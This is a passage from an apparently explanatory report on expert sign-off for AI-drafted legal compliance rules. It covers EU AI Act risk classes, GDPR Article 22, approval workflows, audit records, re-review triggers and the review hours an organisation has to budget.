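For courts, the Commission treats a tool that retrieves legislation as generally outside the high-risk class, and one that resolves an ambiguity or draws a legal conclusion as likely to be in it. A tool that proposes "reasonable certainty" as the meaning of "aware" would probably be high-risk if a judge used it to decide a dispute about a late notification. The same tool wouldn't be high-risk for the company's lawyers, because they don't act on the court's behalf. It also wouldn't fall under the justice heading if a data protection authority used it to investigate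 the company, because the Commission doesn't count these as judicial authorities.

A model that a benefits agency uses to draft general eligibility rules is harder to classify. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether a person is eligible for essential benefits, but none of the Commission's benefits examples involves drafting general rules. The drafting tool doesn't assess individual applicants, which suggests it is outside the high-risk class. However, an approved rule affects far more people than a chatbot's answer to one case handler, and the Commission treats connected AI components as a single system if their joint output materially influences individual decisions.

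A tool that only drafts rules, for experts to approve and ordinary software to apply, is probably not high-risk, but one that also tells case handlers how a rule applies to a particular applicant probably is. The Commission excludes tax remission from the benefits category, so a tool that drafts rules for tax relief is easier to classify.

All of this could change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

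### When a signature counts as a human decision

Data protection law has its own test of human involvement in decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent, but all three require safeguards.

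The Article 33(1) table determines whether a company reports a breach to a regulator, not how anyone treats a particular person, so it doesn't produce decisions of this kind. But software may use a benefits specification to refuse someone's claim. Suppose an agency's system turns down a caretaker because the approved rule is missing an exception. The expert who signed the rule never saw the claim, and may have signed a year earlier. It is hard to see how that signature could count as human involvement in the refusal.

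Having a case worker confirm each refusal may not be enough either. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require meaningful review. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

In the SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice applied Article 22 to a decision split between two organisations. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that had produced the person's score automatically. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would lose protection whenever one company calculated the score and another acted on it.

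SCHUFA concerned a prediction about a person's ability to pay, so a court might treat the output of a fixed eligibility rule differently. But Article 22 isn't limited to predictions, so an agency whose case workers accept nearly every automated refusal shouldn't assume that their approval takes those decisions outside the article.

The UK has had this test in legislation since February 2026. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This wording also suggests that approving the underlying rule isn't enough. UK law allows automated decisions more freely than EU law, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must inform people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene.

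The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh a system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to reject it. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the regulator's more general warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously.

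### Review duties without error rates

Nearly all these rules assume that reviewers can tell how much checking is enough. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers have no way of knowing. To rely on a tool appropriately, a lawyer needs to know how often it fails at the task, how serious the failures are, and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, analysed the rules, reports and training materials on AI in the state's justice system, including Part 161 and Opinion 512.

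In New York, training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate, and a bar association report tells legal aid organisations to set their own baselines for errors. But the bar association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available.

Williams says the institutions make up for the missing evidence with procedures such as written policies, training, small private trials and human review. The court system's technology division approves AI tools for judges and staff, but its approval means only that a tool is technologically safe, not that it suits a given legal task. In a 2026 Mississippi case, *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required its lawyers to check whatever an AI tool produced. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses. Williams criticizes the policy for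 not specifying how much verification the tool and task required.

Omissions support the argument better than *Withers* does, because nobody needs an error rate to know that they should look up a citation. Nothing in a draft points to an authority that is missing from it, and Williams concludes that reviewing the output can't satisfy the duty "even in principle". That is true if the reviewer reads only the draft. But an expert who first lists the requirements of Article 33(1) can find a missing one in minutes, without redoing the rest of the work. The conclusion is more convincing for a long brief, where the missing authority could be anywhere in the case law.

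The claim that nobody has the evidence is also somewhat too strong. The Stanford default-judgment experiment measured how often law students caught defects in debt cases, with and without an AI assistant. But it covered only one task, and a company can't apply the result to privacy lawyers reviewing breach-notification rules.

Williams doubts that the usual statistics can fill the gap, because every generated document is different. In electronic discovery, by contrast, lawyers use software to find relevant documents in a large collection. People can label a sample at reasonable cost and calculate what share of the relevant documents the software found. US courts have accepted that kind of evidence for more than a decade.

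A compliance specification falls between the two. It may contain hundreds of rules, so an auditor can check a sample, and planted errors can be used to measure how many mistakes the reviewer catches. However, experts may disagree about the right answer, and one wrong rule can do more damage than 50 others. A signer would learn much more from a measured catch rate than from a policy of "verify the output", but it still wouldn't be safe to sign the specification unread.

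Williams objects that the work of measuring falls to those least able to do it, such as legal aid organisations, each of which has to start from scratch. People who represent themselves in court have the same review duty as lawyers if the judge has adopted the model rule. A small compliance team has a milder version of this problem because it may sign too few rules to calculate a reliable rate of its own.

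### Legitimacy and blame

Ben Green makes the broader criticism that requiring oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies can then legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the tool is good enough to use.

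This could easily happen with AI-drafted rules. Suppose a benefits agency buys the weaker model from the earlier 400-rule example because an expert will sign every rule. The 12 wrong rules that remain after review then go into use under the expert's name. Without the promise of sign-off, the agency might have rejected the tool or demanded a better one.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when something goes wrong, the human closest to an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and its designers. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of the paper's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had left them poorly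 prepared, and they received much of the blame.

An expert with two days to review 400 rules is in a similar position. The manager who set the deadline doesn't sign the specification, and neither does the vendor whose model dropped an exception. Still, the person who signs doesn't always bear all the consequences. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for the Australian report, and the company pays the GDPR's fines for late notification. Elish's warning applies more inside the organisation, where the expert's signature may be the only one on file.

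### The case for a named signer

Removing the signer wouldn't solve these problems. If a regulator asks why the company starts counting the 72 hours at reasonable certainty, someone has to defend that choice. A model can generate a justification, but only a person can lose a licence or a job over a bad one. Without a named person, the company may also find it harder to establish who knew about the 24-hour cap on investigations and why they accepted it.

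Accountability can also make people check more carefully. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform simulated flight tasks with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from over-relying on the aid. An experiment with students in a simulator doesn't show that the effect lasts through years of routine sign-off, but it does suggest holding experts accountable for accuracy rather than just for finishing on time.

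An expert may also know things that the model doesn't. The company's alert system might produce hundreds of false alarms a day, or its security team might not work at weekends. Either fact would affect whether a rule is workable, and neither appears in the GDPR. This advantage will shrink as organisations give models more of their internal documents, but somebody will still have to notice which facts matter.

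These arguments justify sign-off only if the expert can refuse. An expert who lacks the time, the sources or the authority to reject a draft is close to the person Elish describes. The organisation can reduce that risk by holding the manager who sets the deadline accountable for it, and by requiring evidence that reviews catch errors. Requiring this evidence also partly addresses Green's concern that governments shouldn't rely on human oversight without evidence that it works.

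### What each side would accept as proof

The critics want different things. Williams wants failure rates for each legal task, along with the tool version, jurisdiction and document type, and wants researchers to repeat the measurements as the tools change. A vendor's overall accuracy score wouldn't be enough.

Green's proposal would require evidence earlier, before an agency adopts the tool. The agency would have to justify using it at all and show that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review the case. For benefits rules, suitable evidence would be a trial in which the agency's own experts reviewed drafts under their normal workload, not a signed checklist.

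Elish's argument is about responsibility, so detection rates aren't evidence against it. Investigations of faulty specifications would be better evidence. If they regularly led to changes in deadlines, staffing and vendor contracts, and not just to discipline for the signer, there would be less reason to worry about misplaced blame.

Defenders of sign-off should say what result would change their minds. A fair test would have experts review half of a set of AI drafts, run all the drafts through the same software checks, and count the serious errors left in each half. If expert review removed few errors that the software had missed, accountability would be the only remaining argument for it. There appears to be no published trial of this kind for compliance specifications.

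Even a good trial wouldn't settle how many errors are acceptable. A company may reasonably accept a few mistakes in its own breach-notification rules if it pays the fines, although the people whose data it lost might disagree. A benefits agency that accepts 12 wrong rules in 400 does so on behalf of claimants, who had no part in the decision. Green would put that choice to the public before the agency adopts the tool.

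## Approval controls, records and renewed review

An expert's refusal to sign a rule protects nobody if an engineer can release the rule anyway. The organisation therefore has to build sign-off into the software that stores and releases its rules. Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, describes a similar arrangement for AI models themselves. In Dussert's open-source system, GovLLM, a model goes from testing to live use only after a person approves it, and operators can quarantine it later if its behaviour drifts. Legal rules can follow much the same path:

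| State | What it means | Who can put a rule in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | A candidate interpretation with no effect | The model or the drafter |
| Reviewed | Someone has checked it against the law and written down any problems | Reviewer |
| Approved | A named person has adopted this exact wording | Approver |
| Released | The live system applies it | Release engineer, for approved rules only |

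The model needs its own account, with permission only to write drafts. If it runs under an engineer's account, it can do whatever the engineer can. A prompt instruction not to change approved rules is a weak safeguard because the model may not follow it.

"Reviewed" and "approved" are separate states because people easily mistake a comment for a decision. If a privacy lawyer writes "looks fine to me" under a draft, an engineer may start building from it while the lawyer still expects to see a final version.

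The approver signs each rule individually. If one button approved all 400 rules, nobody could later tell whether the approver had read a particular one. But signing rules one at a time can't reveal a missing rule, so for each legal provision the approver also signs a statement that the rules cover everything the provision requires.

Any edit after approval sends the rule back to draft. Software can enforce this with a hash, a short code that is calculated from the rule's text and changes if even one character is edited. The system stores the hash at approval, calculates it again at release and blocks the rule if the two differ.

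The hash has to cover the code, the tests and any shared definitions as well as the rule's wording. Suppose the company's glossary says that the incident lead is "reasonably certain" once the security team has found copied files, and someone changes it to require a written forensic report. The 72 hours would start days later, although nobody had edited the rule that says when they start.

Even correcting a typo requires a lawyer to approve the text again. Engineers will complain about this, but approving the change takes seconds if the screen highlights the changed words. Letting people mark their own edits as minor would defeat the control, because changing "or" to "and" looks minor but can alter the meaning.

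### Roles and powers

The drafter defines the question, supplies the sources and runs the model. The reviewer checks the result against the law. The approver adopts the rule and is accountable for it, and the release engineer installs the approved version without changing it. In a small company, one lawyer may have to both review and approve. The release engineer should still be someone else, because a person who can both approve and release a rule can skip every check when a deadline is close.

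An approver needs four powers for the signature to mean much. The first is to reject a draft without penalty. If a manager counts approvals per week, or if every rejection requires a meeting while an approval requires only a click, approvers will reject too few drafts. The organisation can even out the effort by requiring a written reason for either decision.

The approver must also be able to require another interpretation. Otherwise, the only choices are to accept the model's interpretation or write a new one unaided, and a tired approver will tend to accept the model's.

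Some questions need an answer from the regulator or outside counsel, so the approver needs a budget for advice and permission to ask. A company that is reluctant to approach the regulator for fear of drawing attention to itself can often ask a general question, such as how long an investigation may last before a controller counts as "aware". If no answer comes, the approver records the question and the date, and decides based on the available sources.

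The approver must be able to stop a release, even one that a customer is waiting for. But if a new law takes effect on Monday and the new rule isn't ready, the old rule will give wrong answers from then on. The organisation should therefore decide beforehand how to handle affected cases during a stop, for example by having a person process them. The same fallback helps when someone discovers a bad rule outside working hours. Whoever is on call can switch the rule off and send cases to a person, but only an approver can authorise a replacement.

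### Two approvers and recorded dissent

Requiring two signatures on everything would double the approval work, and the second signer may just trust the first. A second signature makes more sense where a mistake would affect many people or be hard to undo, where the law supports more than one reading, or where the approver also wrote the draft. The second signer should start from the legal text, for the same reason that a second reviewer should.

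Some rules, such as the 24-hour cap on investigations, need sign-off from both a lawyer and a manager because they combine a legal decision with a business one. Each signer should record which decision they are approving.

If the two approvers disagree about the law, the record should include both views and a set of facts for which they give different results. A more senior lawyer then decides. Until then, the company can sometimes follow the stricter reading, for example by counting the 72 hours from the first alert. A benefits agency often cannot safely do this, because a strict reading of an eligibility rule denies people money they may be entitled to.

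### What the record contains

Here is a record for rule 2 of the fictional company's table, which starts the clock:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Version 3: "Start the clock when the incident lead is reasonably certain that the incident has compromised personal data. Log the time." |
| Law | GDPR, Article 33(1), official text in force on 1 December 2026 |
| Sources | Article 4(12); EDPB Guidelines 9/2022, 2023 version, passage on awareness |
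| Searches without result | Maximum length of an investigation: nothing in the EDPB guidelines |
| Model and prompt | Supplier, model name and version, date, settings, full prompt, source files, unedited draft |
| Expert's change | The draft said "when the security team confirms the breach". Confirmation may come later than reasonable certainty. |
| Rejected reading | Clock starts at the first alert. Most alerts turn out to be false, so an alert alone seldom gives reasonable certainty. |
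| Reasons | Follows the EDPB. Its guidelines don't bind the courts, so the risk remains that a court will choose an earlier moment. |
| Dissent | Second reviewer would start the clock at the alert for one monitor, which has had no false alarms this year. |
| Tests | Reasonably certain Wednesday 09:00. Notice Saturday 09:00: within 72 hours. Notice Saturday 09:01: late. |
| Review again if | The Article or the guidelines change, a court rules on "aware", or an incident lead delays a decision |
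| Signature | Name, role, date, time and hash of the approved version |

The unedited draft belongs in the record because the team may not be able to reproduce it. As in the spacecraft cases, a model's answers can change while its name stays the same.

The expert has to write the reasons for approving or rejecting an interpretation. Two honest sentences from the expert are more useful than a page of justification generated by the model, which would make the record equally convincing whether the review was careful or careless.

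Lawyers may reasonably worry that a frank dissent will help an opponent in a lawsuit. Counsel can advise on who should hold the record and whether legal privilege protects it. Omitting the dissent is a poor solution because the next reviewer would have no warning that the rule about the clock was contested.

The company also has to keep its old rules. Blycha and colleagues propose a legal architecture for AI agents that assesses each act under the law in force at the time. A breach-notification system must do the same. If an authority asks in 2028 about a breach in 2026, the company must be able to produce the rule that applied in 2026, the reasons for it and the name of the person who approved it.

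### What reopens an approved rule

An approval can become outdated without anyone editing the rule. Five kinds of event should trigger a new review:

| Event | Example | What to review |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The legislature changes the time limit | Every rule and test that depends on the changed words |
| New guidance | The EDPB sets a maximum length for investigations | Rules that cite the old guidance, and company choices that filled the gap |
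| Judgment | A court decides when a controller is "aware" | Rules that used or rejected the reading in question |
| Model change | The supplier replaces the model | The drafting tests, and drafts still awaiting approval |
| Incident | A customer finds that a rule ignores an exception | That rule, and others in which the same mistake is likely |

A new model doesn't make an approved rule wrong, since the rule's text stays the same. But if the team discovers that an older model tended to oversimplify exceptions, it should recheck every rule drafted by that model that contains an exception, which the records make easy to find.

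The people who watch for these events will sometimes miss one. High-harm rules should therefore also have an expiry date, perhaps a year after approval, by which an expert confirms that nothing relevant has changed.

To find what an event affects, the team needs links from each clause of the law to the rules based on it, and from each rule to its tests. Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, had a language model turn the breach-notification laws of 13 US states into Python code that stores such links. Maryland, for example, lets a company delay notification if a law enforcement agency determines that it would impede a criminal investigation. A separate paragraph requires notification as soon as reasonably practicable once it would no longer do so. If Maryland changed the grounds for delay, an expert could follow the stored link to the second paragraph, which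 would also need rereading.

The generated code passed 89.4% of the tests that Singhal and Breaux wrote for it. That is enough to save a lot of manual work, but someone still has to check the links, because if one is missing, reviewers won't see a rule that needs review.

Reg2Req, the tool that Nair and Anish built to derive requirements from regulations, produces a similar map, called a traceability matrix. It also records whether a cross-reference imports a definition, limits the clause or does neither. Nair and Anish tested these features less thoroughly than the requirements themselves. The tool first identifies which clauses call for software, with an average F1 score of 0.82 on the GDPR. If it wrongly excludes a clause, no rule will be linked to that clause, so a later amendment to it will appear to affect nothing.

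The tool also leaves out recitals, and it builds its links from references within the legal text. Someone would therefore have to add by hand the links between the EDPB's guidelines and the rule about awareness, and between the 1971 regulation and the rule about weekends. When a law changes, it is safest to compare the old and new texts in full and have an expert mark each changed clause, either with the rules it affects or with "no effect" and a reason.

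### Tracing the proposed change to Article 33

The EU's November 2025 proposal to change the breach-notification deadline and threshold had not become law by early December 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) explains that the member states' agreement in October changed no obligations. The Council and the Parliament still have to adopt a final text, which will set the date from which the new rules apply.

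That may take a while. EU leaders called in March for agreement before the end of 2026, according to the Council of the EU. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, cites a report that the Parliament expects to settle its position only in February 2027. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks within the Parliament have since paused because of divisions in its largest political group.

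In the meantime, the drafter can prepare new versions of the affected rules, but the software should block their approval until they are linked to the final text in the EU's Official Journal. The release engineer then schedules them for the date the amendment applies, which may be later than the date it enters into force.

The Council of the EU's draft from June 2026 gives the team enough wording to practise on:

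| Proposed change | Rules to review | Tests to review |
|---|---|---|
| 96 hours instead of 72 | 4 and 6 | All deadlines, especially notices just before and after the limit |
| Notify only if a high risk is likely | 5 | The breach nobody has assessed; a new case with a moderate risk |
| Notify through a national entry point | 7 | Where the notice goes, before and after the entry point opens |
| EDPB template and lists of circumstances | 4 and 5 | Contents of the notice; the hospital and newsletter cases |

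Rule 7 would change in two stages. Until a country opens its entry point, controllers would keep notifying the authority directly, so the company would need both versions of the rule and someone to watch for the switch. Because the draft places the entry point in a separate EU cybersecurity directive, a later change to that directive could affect rule 7 even if the GDPR stayed the same. The negotiations could also change where notifications go. White reports that the Commission proposed a single EU-level entry point and that the member states prefer national ones.

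The company would also need to review its interpretation of the "high risk" threshold more than once. The EDPB would have nine months from the date the amendments apply to publish lists of circumstances that are, and are not, likely to result in a high risk. Until then, the company would have to decide for itself what "high risk" means. It would then have to compare its interpretation with the lists, and again whenever the EDPB updated them. The draft requires the EDPB to review the lists at least every three years.

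The links wouldn't lead anyone to rule 3, the 24-hour cap on investigations, because the cap isn't based on any clause. But the company chose 24 hours when the limit was 72, and a manager might prefer a longer cap with a limit of 96. The team would notice this only if the record for rule 3 gave the 72-hour limit as a reason for choosing 24.

### How many expert hours

If an expert spends 15 minutes on each of 400 rules, the review takes 100 hours. At five hours of careful reading a day, that is four working weeks for one person, and about six times the 16 hours available to the expert who had two working days. This estimate excludes time for finding missing requirements, making corrections and consulting outside counsel. If a quarter of the rules need renewed review during the year, that adds 25 hours.

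The depth of review can depend on the harm a mistake could cause and how ambiguous the rule is. Giving every rule 15 minutes is easy to plan and defend, but it spends as much time on the address of the data protection authority as on the meaning of "unlikely to result in a risk". Harm depends on how many people a mistake would affect, how badly, and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. Ambiguity depends on how many open terms the rule contains and whether experts or courts read them differently.

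The comparison below divides the same 100 hours in two ways. It assumes that 10% of the draft rules in each group are wrong and that a 15-minute review catches 70% of the errors. In the varied review, an hour is assumed to catch 90%, 20 minutes 75% and five minutes 50%. These rates are illustrative.

| Harm and ambiguity | Rules | Wrong in draft | Left after 15 minutes each | Time with varied depth | Left with varied depth |
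|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 4 | 1.2 | 60 minutes | 0.4 |
| Medium | 120 | 12 | 3.6 | 20 minutes | 3.0 |
| Low | 240 | 24 | 7.2 | 5 minutes | 12.0 |
| Total | 400 | 40 | 12.0 | 100 hours | 15.4 |

Varying the depth of review leaves more errors overall but only a third as many in the rules that matter most. If a wrong rule affects 1,000 people in the high group, 100 in the medium group and ten in the low group, the remaining errors affect 820 people instead of 1,632. This approach is harder to justify if the groups differ little in harm, or if small errors add up, as they might in a payroll system. An organisation that chooses it should say openly that it is accepting more minor errors.

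Potentially harmful errors and ambiguous wording can need different kinds of review. The number 72 is clear, but a typo in it would affect every breach, and a second person can check it in a minute. Interpreting "aware" takes an hour of thought and a comparison of readings. Adding a second approver for all 40 rules in the high group, at an hour each, would bring the total to 140 hours.

Having the model decide how carefully each of the 400 rules should be read saves time, but one mistake can cause another. A model that has missed an exception will classify the rule as simple and put it in the low group, which makes it less likely that anyone finds the exception. A requirement that the model left out won't be in any group. The model may also have little information about harm, which depends on facts such as how many customers the company has.

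GovLLM uses disagreement among several AI judges to decide when a person should step in, and treats close agreement as reliable. Dussert tested four models small enough to run on a laptop as judges on 49 examples of chatbot answers. Their judgments matched the human annotations 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, and changing the order of the questions lowered agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Leading models would probably do much better. Dussert did not test whether disagreement among judges identifies unclear law, and leaves that to future work.

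A safer procedure is for an expert to set the depth of review for each legal provision before the model drafts anything. The model can then move a provision to a deeper review, for instance because it found a competing interpretation, but never to a lighter one. Auditors should also check in depth a random sample of the provisions assigned a light review, because sorting mistakes do the most damage there.

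### When to pause the assistant

Pausing the assistant means that the model writes no new drafts and nobody approves those already waiting. Experts go back to writing by hand, and released rules stay in force unless the problem affects them too. Each of these events should cause a pause:

- The supplier changes the model, or the team's standard test cases start to give different results, and nobody has yet rerun the full set.
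- The system has given the model an outdated text or the law of the wrong country.
- A serious error has reached a released rule, and the team can't explain how it got through.
- Seeded errors or audits give a worse result than a limit the organisation set in advance.
- The queue of drafts has grown so long that approvers can't give each rule the time its group requires.
- No one with the authority to reject a draft is available.

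The organisation should set separate limits for different kinds of error. GovLLM gives each model a weighted overall score but also excludes any model that falls below the minimum on a single criterion. Suppose a drafting assistant scores 0.95 each for quotations, conditions and exceptions, but 0.55 for completeness. Its average of 0.85 looks acceptable, although the assistant leaves out a large share of what the law requires. If the organisation set a minimum of 0.8 for each criterion, it would pause the assistant.

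A pause need not cover all drafts. If the model mishandles chains of exceptions, the team can stop using it for provisions that contain them and continue with the rest. But an outdated source library may have affected any draft, so the pause should cover all of them until someone has found out which ones used the old text.

Any approver should be able to start a pause immediately. Before it ends, the team should find the cause of the problem, correct it, and get good results on both the test cases that failed and new ones. The new cases are needed because a team can easily adjust a prompt until it passes the cases it already knows. The manager whose work the pause has delayed should not decide when to restart.
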